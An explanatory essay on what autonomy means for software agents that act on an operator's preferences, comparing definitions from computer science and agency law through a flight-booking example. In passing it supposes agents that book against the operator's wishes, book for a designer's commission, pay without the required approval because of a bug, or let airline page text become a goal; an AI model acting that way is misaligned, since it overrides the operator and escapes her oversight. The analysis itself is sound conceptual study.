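# What autonomy means for software agents acting on a human operator's preferences

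## What is a software agent, and whom does it act for?

A software agent is a computer program that perceives its situation, then chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Many agents act on somebody's behalf. OpenAI's first agent, released in January 2025, used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling, much as a person would, and could order groceries, reserve a restaurant table or book a flight. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, distinguishes such programs from the language models inside them, which produce text when asked. An agent takes a goal, works out a plan, and acts on websites and other software with little human involvement. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a traveller who asks an agent for two weeks in Bora Bora, with beach time "but also some cool experiences", and finds within the hour that it has booked and paid for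 everything.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that "agent" still has no standard definition, some fifty years after computer scientists took up the term, and that the companies building agents stress different things. OpenAI describes "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". OpenAI's description emphasizes whom the work is for, while Anthropic's emphasizes what controls the steps, so a program could easily meet one description but not the other.

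Franklin and Graesser's 1996 paper, *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?*, is still useful for deciding which programs count as agents at all. It collected ten definitions from the field. The loosest, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment and acting on it. That includes every program if input counts as perceiving and output as acting, so Franklin and Graesser added conditions. An agent's actions must affect what it senses later, it must keep running over time, and it must act "in pursuit of its own agenda", which for software means goals that a designer put there. A payroll program fails this test because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and it stops after each run until somebody starts it again. A spell checker that runs on command fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects text as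 a person types might pass. A thermostat also passes, which Franklin and Graesser accepted in order to have a definition at all.

### Automation and adaptation

A toaster's timer is not an agent. It counts down the same two minutes whether the slot holds frozen bread, a thin slice or nothing. It is automated in the plain sense that a designer fixed its response in advance, and it repeats that response without sensing whether it suits the conditions. A thermostat does sense conditions. It reads the temperature and switches the heating on, which changes its next reading. But a designer fixed its rule too, so it will heat an empty house all winter if nobody turns it down.

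Beyond that, agents differ by degree. Lassiter and Bent describe a "reactive" design, in which an agent follows rules that pair each condition with an action, and a "deliberative" one, in which it keeps an internal picture of the world and reasons about what to do. A purely reactive agent can handle only situations that its designers anticipated. Desai and Riedl draw a similar line between older software agents, such as web crawlers and automated trading systems, and agents that run on large language models. The older agents have a finite set of responses, even if it is too large to test in full, whereas nobody can list every response a language model might give. If the Bora Bora flight is sold out, a language-model agent may check the day before, try another airline or ask the traveller, although no programmer wrote a rule for sold-out flights.

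Engineers usually begin to speak of autonomy somewhere along this scale, where a system selects its own action in circumstances that nobody specified. The scale has no natural point at which automation stops. It does distinguish working unattended from adapting, which people confuse, since a device such as a timer can work unattended for years without adapting to anything.

Agents also have to adapt to each other. In a multi-agent system, several agents act and affect one another. In Franklin and Graesser's notation, $E(t)$ is the state of the environment at time $t$, and each agent senses only a portion of it. With a single agent, the next state depends on that agent's actions, $A$, and on everything else that changes the environment, $P$. With several agents, it depends on $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and $P$, so part of what each agent senses is the effect of the others' actions. Their example, a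 program called Sumpy, ran in a computer's file system and consisted of smaller agents that moved around it, compressed files, made backups, and put Sumpy to sleep when the machine was busy. Those agents all served one purpose, whereas a shopper's agent and a seller's pricing agent act for people who want different prices.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Franklin and Graesser noticed that the ten definitions drew on two ordinary uses of the word "agent", which can mean someone who acts or someone who acts in place of another with permission. They based their own definition on the broader use, since anyone who acts in place of another is also acting. Computer scientists have mostly done the same. Lawyers use the narrower sense, which carries legal consequences.

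The standard American definition of agency is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a scholarly summary of the common law that courts rely on. Agency in this sense is a relationship in which one person, the principal, shows assent to another, the agent, acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The relationship is "fiduciary", meaning that the agent must be loyal to the principal and put the principal's interests ahead of the agent's own. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, treats control and loyalty as essential: the principal may give new instructions along the way and may end the agent's authority, even if ending it breaks a contract. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, defines an agent more simply in *Agent and Principal*, as someone who performs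 services for another person under an agreement and subject to that person's control.

An agent extends what a principal can do. In DeMott's account, the agent is an extension of the principal's legal personality, so the law treats what the agent does within its authority as the principal's own act. In an example from Desai and Riedl, a manager tells an assistant to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for an overnight courier, although competitors charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because a reasonable person given the same instruction could have believed that it covered the more expensive service.

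Usage outside the law adds to the confusion. DeMott points out that economists use "principal" and "agent" for many arrangements in which one party's conduct affects another's interests, even if neither represents the other. Philosophers use "agency" for a property of beings to which we can attribute purposes and desires.

A program can meet a computer scientist's definition of an agent without being an agent in a lawyer's sense. Perplexity sells a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon at the user's direction. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows, sends them to Perplexity's servers for analysis, and receives instructions on where to go next. The assistant plausibly meets all three of Franklin and Graesser's conditions: each step changes the page that the next screenshot captures, the assistant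 continues through a series of such steps, and it pursues a goal, since its designers built it to complete whatever errand the user sets. Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted a lower court's order against Perplexity. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person, that the assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon.

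That ruling interprets one word in one statute. The judges expressly declined to set up a general regime for AI agents, and they relied heavily on the fact that the user's own browser, never Perplexity's servers, communicated with Amazon. The *Restatement* is the better authority on the law of agency itself. It classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" (quoted in Wu (2026), *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*), because a program cannot hold rights or incur obligations. The underlying premise, which Powell states flatly, is that a principal or an agent must be a person.

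In *Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White question whether an agent must be a legal person. They cite Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. The example shows that a legal system can let a non-person represent somebody, but it gives no reason why a modern one should, and the *Restatement* does not allow it.

### The operator and the other parties

A software agent's operator is the person on whose behalf it acts. Chopra and White prefer this word to "user" because the person using an agent is not always the one it acts for. A shopper who types into a retailer's website is using the retailer's agent, but the agent works for the retailer, which is therefore the operator. Chopra and White also use "principal" as a synonym, by analogy with human agents. Strictly, a principal is a person who authorises another to act for them, so someone whose agent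 the law treats as a mere tool is an operator but not a principal.

Some AI companies use the same words differently. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, reserve "operators" for those who build products on Anthropic's platform and "users" for the people who then interact with those products. Their "principals" are all the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, Anthropic included. If a hotel chain builds a booking assistant on Claude, Anthropic's operator is the chain. "Deploying company" is a clearer name for a business in that position, because whether the assistant really acts for the chain or for the guest is often the very thing in dispute. (OpenAI's browser agent of January 2025, to make matters worse, was a product called "Operator".)

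The designer builds the agent and sets its goals and limits, though one firm may train the underlying model while another builds the product around it. A third party is anyone else the agent deals with or affects. In the Amazon dispute, the shopper is the operator, Perplexity is both the designer and the deploying company, and Amazon is a third party. These roles vary by product. If Amazon deploys a shopping agent to sell its own goods, Amazon is the operator and the shopper is the third party, although the shopper's screen may look much the same.

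### What the operator wants

A preference is an operator's ranking of outcomes, such as one trip over another, or staying at home over both. Some preferences are stated, as when the traveller bound for Bora Bora asked for two weeks and a beach. Others are revealed by choices, as when somebody has paid extra for a direct flight on nearly every past booking, though the inference can be wrong if, for example, an employer was paying. The operator has never expressed the rest, such as not wanting a hotel next to a building site, which few people think to mention.

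Askell and Carlsmith use similar layers. They distinguish between a person's immediate desires, the final goals behind a request, and background standards that the person might not mention even if asked about those goals. A programmer who wants one bug fixed presumably also wants the whole program to run, and would be dismayed to get it back in another programming language.

The layers matter because an agent can follow an instruction without satisfying the preference behind it. Following Russell and Norvig, Desai and Riedl call the gap between true preferences and the stated objective the value alignment problem. The gap hardly arises for a chess program confined to the board, since "win within the rules" covers everything the programmer wants. It arises immediately for a self-driving car, because a car instructed only to be safe could stay in the garage. An agent's fidelity is how closely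 its actions match its operator's preferences, so it depends on which preferences one counts.

### Self-government and legal standing

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law, and the Greeks used it to describe cities that lived under their own laws. Its root meaning is still self-government, including in medical ethics, where a patient's autonomy is the right to decide about treatment. Calverley (2007) traces this version of autonomy to liberal individualism.

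"Autonomous" is an awkward word for software built to serve. A booking agent gets its goal from the traveller and its limits from the designer, and the better it serves, the less it seems to govern itself. Engineers still call it autonomous, usually because nobody directs each step. Some go further. Calverley reports a 2003 definition by Henry Hexmoor, Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone under which a device is autonomous when it faithfully carries out its human operator's preferences. Franklin and Graesser had earlier imagined an agent whose only drive is to do what George tells him, so he consults George and then obeys. They counted him as autonomous because the drive to obey is his own, but conceded that he is a borderline case. A sceptic will say that this argument depends entirely on calling the drive "his own".

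Chopra and White define a legal person as an entity that is the subject of legal rights and obligations. It can typically sue, be sued and hold property in its own name. A company is the everyday example of a legal person that is not human. English admiralty law also lets a claimant sue a ship, and other legal systems have recognised temples and idols. Humans have not always counted as legal persons. United States law once treated slaves as non-persons, and until the mid-nineteenth century English law gave a married woman, for most purposes, no legal personality separate from her husband's. Calverley therefore proposes to keep "human" for the species and "person" for what the law creates.

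A software agent's legal standing here means its status before the law as a tool, as a representative able to bind its operator, or as a legal person. This is broader than the sense lawyers often use, which is the right to bring a particular lawsuit. Autonomy may have little to do with which status an agent gets. A company is a legal person although it can act only through people, while a software agent that can book a holiday unaided has no legal personality. The two questions to answer are what makes an agent autonomous when it acts on somebody else's preferences, and whether being autonomous should affect its legal standing.

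## How can an agent be autonomous by carrying out its operator's preferences?

Hexmoor, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2003) defined a device as autonomous when it "faithfully carries the human's preferences and performs actions accordingly". The definition appears in "A Prospectus on Agent Autonomy", the opening chapter of the research collection *Agent Autonomy*. Calverley (2011) quotes it in *Analytic Functionalism as a Foundation for the Contention that a Non-Biological Machine*, a thesis on whether a machine could be a legal person. This account can be called "autonomy as fidelity".

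Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, quote more of the passage. Its main concern is for the agent "to acquire and to adapt to human preferences and guidance", and the word "autonomous" connotes "a sense of the agent's autonomy from the human". The passage therefore contains two ideas, that the agent does what the human would want and that the human is not involved. Most of the difficulties with the definition arise because an agent can satisfy either one without the other.

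The definition seems less strange given what people hoped agents would do. In *Autonomy*, the next chapter of the same book, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe describe a vision of agents as "surrogate selves" that roam the online world making money and closing deals for their users, "with complete autonomy and integrity with regards to user likes and dislikes". They admit this vision is a little rosy. But someone who wants a surrogate does want both autonomy and respect for their preferences, because an agent can save them work and stand in for them only if it follows their tastes without needing constant instructions.

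### Three points of reference

In Calverley's account of the chapter by Hexmoor and colleagues, an agent can be autonomous in relation to its human operator, to other agents, or to its own capacities. The definition above covers only autonomy in relation to the operator.

When an agent deals with other agents, its autonomy is a matter of how they relate to each other. They negotiate to get tasks done, and each should "exert a degree of discretion". An agent that buys plane tickets might bargain with an airline's agent over the price of a seat. Calverley notes that the operator still influences the agent by deciding beforehand how much weight it gives to each consideration.

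An agent can also have autonomy over itself, meaning that it manages its own capabilities, "its own liberties and what it allows itself to experience" of the outside world. For example, it might stop reading airlines' promotional messages because they distort its choices. Calverley considers this sense of autonomy the closest to what the law means by responsibility. In a 2007 talk, he credited this sense to the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, but the thesis traces it to the 2003 chapter and mentions Boden only for a similar view. The thesis is probably right, because Hexmoor's *A model of absolute autonomy and power* (2002) had already described an "absolute" autonomy that consists in an agent's liberty over preferences.

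These kinds of autonomy can conflict. An agent that is free to decide that departure times don't matter has more autonomy over itself, but it will serve an operator badly if she hates flying at night. According to the publisher's description of the book that Hexmoor and colleagues edited, people want agents to be "highly independent" and to "harmonize their goals and actions with humans", among other qualities. The description doesn't specify which of these two should take priority when an agent can't do both.

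### Acquiring, adapting and acting

Suppose an operator has to fly to a conference and asks an agent to book the flight. She wants to pay at most 400 euros, avoid overnight stops and leave in the morning. To be autonomous in relation to her, the agent has to acquire these preferences, adapt to them, and then act on them without further direction.

An agent can't easily learn all of its operator's preferences. When an operator asks it to book a trip, she might type in a price limit, and the agent might infer that she prefers morning departures because nine of her last ten bookings left before noon. She may never mention that she doesn't want an overnight stop, because it doesn't occur to her that anybody would book one. Even the limit she typed is ambiguous, since 400 euros may be the most her employer will reimburse or just a round number that sounded reasonable.

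The agent finds four flights. She would pay 200 euros to avoid an overnight stop and 90 to avoid an afternoon departure, so the last column adds these amounts to the price of any flight with those drawbacks.

| Flight | Price | Departure | Overnight stop | Price plus drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | €380 | 07:40 | No | €380 |
| Overnight | €290 | 09:15 | Yes | €490 |
| Afternoon | €350 | 15:30 | No | €440 |
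| Expensive | €430 | 08:30 | No | €430 |

While the early flight is available, the agent needs to know only her three wishes, because that flight satisfies them all. If it sells out, each remaining flight breaks one wish, and the agent needs to know how she ranks them. If her limit of 400 euros is firm, the afternoon flight is best, at 440 against 490 for the overnight one (lower is better). If the limit is soft, the expensive flight is best, at 430. The right booking therefore depends on whether her limit is firm, which she never said and the agent may have had no reason to ask.

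Adapting means responding when her preferences change, or when the agent discovers that it misread them. Suppose she writes an hour later that her first meeting has moved to the following day, so she no longer cares when she leaves. The 90-euro drawback disappears, and the afternoon flight, at 350 euros, is now 30 euros better than the early one. An agent that learned her preferences once and never updated them would still book the early flight.

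The agent then chooses a flight, pays and files the ticket without consulting its operator again. This is its "autonomy from the human". She no longer has to attend to the task, so the freedom is at least as much hers as the agent's. That is odd for a definition of the agent's autonomy, but it fits the idea of a surrogate well.

The definition as quoted doesn't limit how much of the operator's time the agent may take to learn her preferences. An agent could ask her forty questions over half an hour and then book a flight without further help. If she could have booked it herself in fifteen minutes, the agent has saved her no time. It seems sensible to count the time she spends answering questions against the agent's autonomy from her, even if it asks them all before it starts to act.

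### Four ways to book the flight

An agent can act with or without intervention, and in either case the result may or may not match the operator's preferences. We assume here that the early flight is still available and that the operator's wishes haven't changed.

| What happens | Does she intervene? | Does the booking match? | Autonomous under the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books the early flight while she is at work | No | Yes | Yes |
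| The agent asks her to decide each step, then books the early flight | Yes | Yes | Depends on the reading |
| The agent books the overnight flight while she is at work | No | No | No |
| The agent proposes the overnight flight, she objects, and it books the afternoon flight instead | Yes | No | No |

The agent that asks about every step is a hard case because it carries its operator's preferences faithfully and acts on them, so the key sentence, taken alone, seems to include it. Franklin and Graesser's imaginary agent that consults George and then obeys him would qualify too. But an ordinary web form also books exactly the flight the operator clicks on, and nobody thinks the form is autonomous. The definition has to include the phrase about autonomy from the human, because otherwise almost any working software would qualify.

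With that phrase included, only the unattended agent that books the early flight is autonomous. Most engineers would agree that this agent is autonomous, but they would probably say the same of the one that books the overnight flight while she is at work, since it chose the flight, paid for it and finished the job without help.

### Is fidelity the same thing as autonomy?

An obvious objection is that the definition doesn't separate being autonomous from doing the job well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. It grades autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operating the agent to observing it.

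The booking agent shows why it helps to distinguish an agent's autonomy from its ability. If its designer removes the button the operator uses to approve purchases, the agent has more autonomy but is no better at finding flights. If the designer instead gives it a more complete list of fares, it finds better flights, but the operator's role stays the same. If autonomy is defined as fidelity, the more complete list could be enough to make the agent autonomous.

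The definition also makes an agent's autonomy depend on facts the agent can't access. Suppose an operator asks her agent to book the early flight, then decides she would rather leave after lunch but tells nobody before the agent makes the booking. The booking doesn't match what she now wants, so under the definition the agent wasn't autonomous in making it. The same program taking the same steps would have been autonomous if she hadn't changed her mind.

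A defender can answer that "faithfully" describes how an agent works, whatever the result. A messenger who takes a letter to the address on the envelope is faithful even if the recipient has moved. On this reading, the agent stays autonomous even if the operator changes her mind without telling it or the airline lists the wrong departure time. It isn't autonomous if it has recorded her wishes correctly, has the early flight on its list and books the overnight one anyway. This is a better definition, and the wording allows it, since "carries" suggests taking the preferences along and consulting them. Calverley's 2007 paraphrase uses "carries out", which sounds more like getting the result. But even the better definition still ties autonomy to how well the agent serves its operator.

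It is also unclear how closely an agent must follow its operator's preferences to count as autonomous. Under the sentence from 2003, a device is either autonomous or not, but an agent can satisfy preferences to different degrees. The overnight flight satisfies two of the three wishes and costs 110 euros less than the limit. A nonstop morning flight for 401 euros would exceed the limit by one euro.

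The definition works worst for an unsupervised agent that departs from its operator's preferences. On this account, the agent has no autonomy even though nobody is controlling it, whereas most people would complain that it had too much. The definition also removes a useful way of describing the problem, because "an autonomous agent did something its operator didn't want" becomes close to a contradiction.

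Luck and colleagues suggest a better way to connect autonomy and fidelity, although they were not discussing this definition. They compare an agent to an employee who is new to a task. The employer supervises at first and gives the employee more autonomy as they come to trust the employee to do the task correctly. Fidelity here is a reason for giving somebody autonomy, not what autonomy consists of. An employee who spends far too much on a company card had the same freedom to spend as a careful colleague, even if the employer then takes the card away.

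In practice the connection is close, and a little arithmetic shows why. Let $c$ be the time the operator needs to check a booking, $L$ the time she needs to put a wrong one right, and $p$ the share of bookings that the agent gets wrong. If a check catches every error early enough to fix it at no cost, checking takes $c$ per booking and not checking costs her $pL$ on average. She does better to stop checking when

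$$p < \frac{c}{L}.$$

If a check takes three minutes and a repair takes an hour, checking every booking saves the operator time only when the agent gets more than one in twenty wrong. She should therefore still check the work of an agent that errs once in ten bookings, even if its design never requires her approval, but not that of an agent that errs once in a hundred. The 2003 definition is probably right in that an operator is free of a task only if she can safely ignore it, which depends on how faithful the agent is.

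An operator also has to know how faithfully the agent follows her preferences. Luck and colleagues ask how often someone should check the performance of an agent with adjustable independence, and whether the agent itself should decide when to ask for help. They regard both questions as open. A short trial provides limited evidence, because an agent that gets one booking in ten wrong still has about a 12% chance of making twenty good ones in a row. After those twenty, an operator could easily conclude that she can stop checking.

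### The thermostat again

A thermostat set to 20 degrees seems to be autonomous on this account, because it maintains the temperature its owner chose without anyone having to think about it. But it adapts only to the room, so if its owner comes to prefer 17 degrees at night, it will still heat to 20. If adapting is a requirement, as the longer passage suggests, an ordinary thermostat is not autonomous, but one that learns from its owner's adjustments is.

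The answer also depends on how one describes the preference. A toaster's timer fully satisfies a preference for two minutes of heat, but not a preference for brown toast. People usually want the toast, so most timers don't fully satisfy their users' preferences. A thermostat does better because it measures temperature, which is the outcome its owner cares about.

Goodrich and colleagues consider a thermostat that has twenty minutes to cool a room to a chosen temperature using an air conditioner. If the air conditioner is powerful enough, the thermostat succeeds from any starting temperature up to 30 degrees, the warmest they consider, so it gets a perfect score on their formal measure of how far a machine can manage without help. They call it autonomous in the sense that it needs no human input, but not in the sense of being capable of many interesting behaviours.

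Defining autonomy as fidelity to the operator's preferences leaves out that distinction. A thermostat serves one simple preference and nearly always satisfies it, while a booking agent has to serve several, including some its operator never mentioned, and will sometimes get one wrong. By this definition, the thermostat is more autonomous. That is very different from what people mean when they say that agents are becoming more autonomous, though someone could accept the result.

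### Autonomous from whom, and for what?

Two of the three people behind the definition also gave the best reply to these objections. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argued that autonomy is relational, and separated autonomy in carrying out a task from autonomy in what motivates it. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, call autonomy "a relational and situated notion". An agent is autonomous from a particular party, for a particular goal and a particular resource it needs, if it does not depend on that party for them. The question "Is this agent autonomous?" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the party, the resource and the goal.

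Treating autonomy as relative to a particular party and a particular matter works well for the thermostat, because we don't have to decide whether it is autonomous overall. It is autonomous from the householder in when it switches the heating on, but depends on the householder for the target temperature. The booking agent is autonomous from its operator in picking a flight, but depends on her for the destination and the budget. It also depends on the airline for a list of fares and on her bank to release the money.

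The relational view also weakens an earlier objection. In *Considerations for Flexible Autonomy within BDI Intelligent Agent Architectures* (1999), Huber objected to definitions that count an agent as autonomous even if an outside force completely dominates its goals, calling this "completely antithetical to the idea of autonomy". An agent whose whole purpose is to serve somebody else's preferences seems an even clearer example of such domination. But Huber also treats autonomy as a relation to outside influences, and measures it separately for an agent's goals, beliefs, intentions and capabilities. On that approach, a faithful agent can have very little autonomy over its goals and a good deal over its plans, and the remaining disagreement is about which of these should be called autonomy.

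The reply does less to explain how fidelity to the operator's preferences bears on autonomy. If autonomy means not depending on the operator to choose a flight, the agent that booked the overnight flight was just as autonomous as the one that booked the early flight, because she intervened in neither case. On this definition, an agent's autonomy doesn't depend on whether it was faithful to her preferences.

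One can bring fidelity back by defining the goal as a flight that satisfies her three wishes, not just any flight to the right city. An agent that keeps booking overnight stops cannot reach that goal unless she steps in, so it depends on her in Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms. This seems right for an incompetent agent, which isn't independent of the person who has to correct its mistakes.

An agent can fail to carry out its operator's preferences even when it doesn't need the operator's help. Suppose an agent has all its operator's wishes on record and has found an early flight that meets them, but it books an overnight flight because its designer earns a commission from that airline. The agent lacks independence from its designer. Perhaps the best argument for calling a faithful agent autonomous, then, is that only its operator is steering it. But this argument fails if the agent books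 the overnight flight because of a software fault. No outsider is steering that agent, and it is acting without supervision, so it is hard to see what it lacks except accuracy.

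## What do other definitions of agent autonomy require?

Many computer scientists consider an agent autonomous if it acts without anyone helping or stopping it. An agent that books an overnight flight on its own while its operator is at work meets this definition, even if the booking goes against one of her wishes. Others also require that the agent have its own goals, or that nobody be entitled to call it back. Some roboticists measure autonomy by how often a machine reaches its goal without help.

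### Acting without intervention

Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) gave a definition that later papers often cite. As Franklin and Graesser quote it, autonomous agents work "without the direct intervention of humans or others" and must have "some kind of control" over their actions and internal state. Wooldridge and Jennings list taking the initiative as a separate property, so an agent can be autonomous without ever starting anything itself. The unattended booking agent meets this definition whichever flight it picks. The operator's price limit presumably isn't direct intervention, since she set it beforehand.

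The requirement of control is vaguer. Sanchis (2007), in *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute*, points out that people don't fully control their internal state or everything they do, and nobody concludes that they lack autonomy. Sanchis also reports that Jennings and Wooldridge accept as autonomous agents both a thermostat and xbiff, a small background program that notifies Unix users when mail has arrived. If both have "some kind of control", that control must be very limited.

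Barber, Goel and Martin (2000) narrowed the requirement to decisions. Under their definition, quoted by Goodrich and colleagues, an autonomous agent pursues its goals "without intervention by any other agent in the decision-making processes" that determine how to pursue them. If the operator's bank blocks her card just as the agent pays for a flight, the bank has intervened in the purchase but not in the choice of flight. The agent is still autonomous under Barber and colleagues' definition, but arguably not under Wooldridge and Jennings's. Neither definition restricts who chooses the goal.

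Agents can share decisions, so autonomy in this sense comes in degrees. Sanchis describes four levels in Barber's work:

1. The agent carries out another agent's orders.
2. It works with other agents toward a common goal.
3. It plans and carries out its own actions.
4. It plans for other agents as well as for itself.

According to Luck and colleagues, an agent has less autonomy when it shares a decision with more agents. If the operator and her agent choose a flight together, the agent has some autonomy, and it has less if her employer's travel agent joins in. They assess autonomy separately for each goal, so an agent could be autonomous about flights while taking orders about hotels. The top level of their scale looks more like power over others than self-government, because an agent that chose flights for six other agents would outrank one that chose only its own.

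Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. Suppose a developer built the booking agent to wait for approval before paying, but a bug let it pay without waiting. The agent acted autonomously in Wooldridge and Jennings's sense, because nobody intervened. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, the agent still has the level of autonomy its developer intended, and the purchase was a malfunction.

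They also separate autonomy from agency, which they treat as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

Their five levels follow the role that remains for the user. Confusingly for our purposes, they call the user an "operator" only at the lowest level, where the user does most of the work. Flight booking might look like this at each level:

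| Level | User's role | How the booking might go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | She plans and books the trip, and the agent suggests searches or summarises fares when she wants help |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can edit the agent's plan or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and searches, asks about her preferences, and takes comments but doesn't hand over the controls |
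| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything up to the purchase, which she approves |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays, and she can watch |

A developer can build all five versions with the same model, tools and computer. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's browser agent of January 2025 at level 2, which may seem low for a product that could buy groceries.

Robotics has an older ten-level scale of this kind, which goes back to Thomas Sheridan. Goodrich and colleagues group the levels into remote control (level 1), "ask-then-do" (2 to 5), "do-then-tell" (6 to 9) and full autonomy (10). They observe that the levels are defined on the assumption that the machine is capable, and specify who may start, stop or interrupt its actions.

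None of these definitions distinguishes the agent that books the early flight from the one that books the overnight flight. Lassiter and Bent also separate autonomy from performance in their 2026 survey. They treat autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance, and list the ability to form and achieve objectives as a different dimension.

### Goals of the agent's own

Castelfranchi distinguished executive autonomy, the freedom to choose the means to a goal that someone else has set, from motivational autonomy (usually called goal autonomy in later work), which concerns the goals themselves. An unsupervised booking agent has only executive autonomy, because it still pursues someone else's goal.

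Castelfranchi and Falcone's relational claims about autonomy take the form "$x$ is autonomous about $m$ with respect to $y$." For example, the unattended agent ($x$) is autonomous about the choice of flight ($m$) with respect to its operator ($y$), but not about whether she goes to the conference.

*Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, 2012) collects commentaries on a review of designs for intelligent machines. Castelfranchi's commentary describes an agent with goal autonomy as "guided by its own internal motives". An agent without it only executes orders, with some freedom over when and how to act. This fairly describes the booking agent, which can wait a day for a cheaper fare or switch airlines but can't decide that the trip is a waste of money.

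An agent with goals of its own can still work for somebody else, by adopting that person's goal. Castelfranchi (2011), in *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, a conference talk, defines adoption as follows:

$$\text{Goal-adopt}(x, y, p) = \text{R-Goal}\big(x,\ p,\ \text{Bel}(x, \text{Goal}(y, p))\big)$$

In words, $x$ has the goal $p$ because $x$ believes that $y$ has the goal $p$, and only for as long as $x$ believes it. (The R stands for a goal that is relative to a belief.) Suppose the operator writes that the conference is off. An agent that had adopted her goal would stop looking for flights, because it would no longer believe that she wants a ticket. An agent with "buy a ticket" written into it might keep looking. Adoption therefore makes an agent follow its operator's changes of mind, which is close to what autonomy as fidelity requires.

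But an agent also needs a motive for adopting a goal. Castelfranchi's condition in 1995 was "self-interested goal adoption", meaning that an autonomous agent adopts another's goal only as a means to its own. A human travel agent meets this condition by booking a traveller's flight to earn a fee. In the 2011 talk, Castelfranchi illustrates this kind of exchange with Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker, but relaxes the condition. People can also adopt a goal because they share it or, rarely, for the other person's sake, since "self-motivated" doesn't mean "selfish". This is an improvement, because a friend who books your flight out of kindness is no less autonomous than a travel agent who charges for it.

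The software agent has no obvious comparable motive, since it earns no fee and presumably isn't her friend. Castelfranchi distinguishes goals an agent adopts from goals "imposed/written from outside", which leave it no real choice, and says that an agent can adopt even an order if it is able to disobey. Some agents can refuse requests, for instance because their developer trained them to turn down anything that looks like card fraud. That gives an agent something like a choice, but the motive for refusing came from the developer. Philosophers from Kant to Harry Frankfurt have similarly asked what makes a person's motives their own.

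Castelfranchi also required protection against influence. Outsiders can give an autonomous agent a new goal only by first changing its beliefs, and the agent checks new information for relevance and credibility before accepting it. Promises and threats can't make the agent believe something, a rule Castelfranchi names after Pascal. An agent designed this way would treat "book now or lose this fare" on an airline's page as a claim to check rather than a goal to pursue.

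Huber measured this protection by counting the layers of reasoning and representation between an outside influence and the agent's goals, along the shortest route. A score of zero would mean that outsiders control the goals directly, and an infinite score would mean that nobody could influence them, which Huber thinks would probably indicate "a completely sociopathic agent".

By this count, a booking agent that turns the operator's message straight into a goal scores 1, for the single step of processing. An agent that first records the message as a belief, then reasons about whether to act on it, scores 3, because it has added a representation and a second process. Using the shortest route is sensible because an agent then scores 1 if text on an airline's page can become a goal in one step, however carefully it handles messages from its operator. But the measure ignores the quality of the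 checks, so an agent with five layers that approve everything could score high.

Franklin and Graesser require much less, since they count goals that a designer built in as an agent's "own agenda". The unattended booking agent therefore qualifies. The version that asks its operator to decide every step, like their agent that always consults George, also qualifies, though only just.

### Objects, agents and motivations

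In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) tried to define exactly how serving a goal differs from having one's own. They used Z, a notation for specifying software, to describe three nested classes. An object is anything with a set of attributes and a set of actions it can perform. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which is a state of affairs to bring about in the environment. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

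The agents in Luck and d'Inverno's scheme needn't be intelligent, or even do very much. A cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it then serves that person's goal. When it serves nobody's purpose, it is just an object again. Luck and d'Inverno believe the cup satisfies a goal without literally having one.

Motivations are desires or preferences that can give rise to goals. Greed, for example, might lead somebody to form the goal of robbing a bank, but it doesn't itself describe a state of affairs to achieve.

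Motivations are introduced because agents get goals from one another. The booking agent gets its goal from the traveller, who may have got hers from a manager. If every goal came from another agent, the chain would never begin, so some agents have to generate goals themselves. This argument is convincing, but it shows only that some agent in the chain must have motivations. That agent can be the traveller or the manager, and the booking agent can work well without motivations.

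Whether a software agent acting on a human operator's preferences has any autonomy depends on what counts as autonomy. Luck and d'Inverno treat generating goals as a mark of it. They describe a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, defined in terms of fitting tyres to cars; hunger, which concerns its power level; and self-preservation, which concerns avoiding breakdowns. When its battery runs low, the robot can drop the goal of fitting tyres and form a goal of recharging.

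However, fitting tyres is what the car maker wants the robot to do. If that can be the robot's motivation, then a booking agent's motivation can be to keep its operator's travel cheap and punctual. Suppose an agent with this standing preference notices that an airline has cancelled the operator's flight, and sets itself the goal of finding another. Nobody told it to, so it has generated a goal from a motivation, as the robot did. A simpler agent that buys one ticket on request and then stops would have a goal but no motivation.

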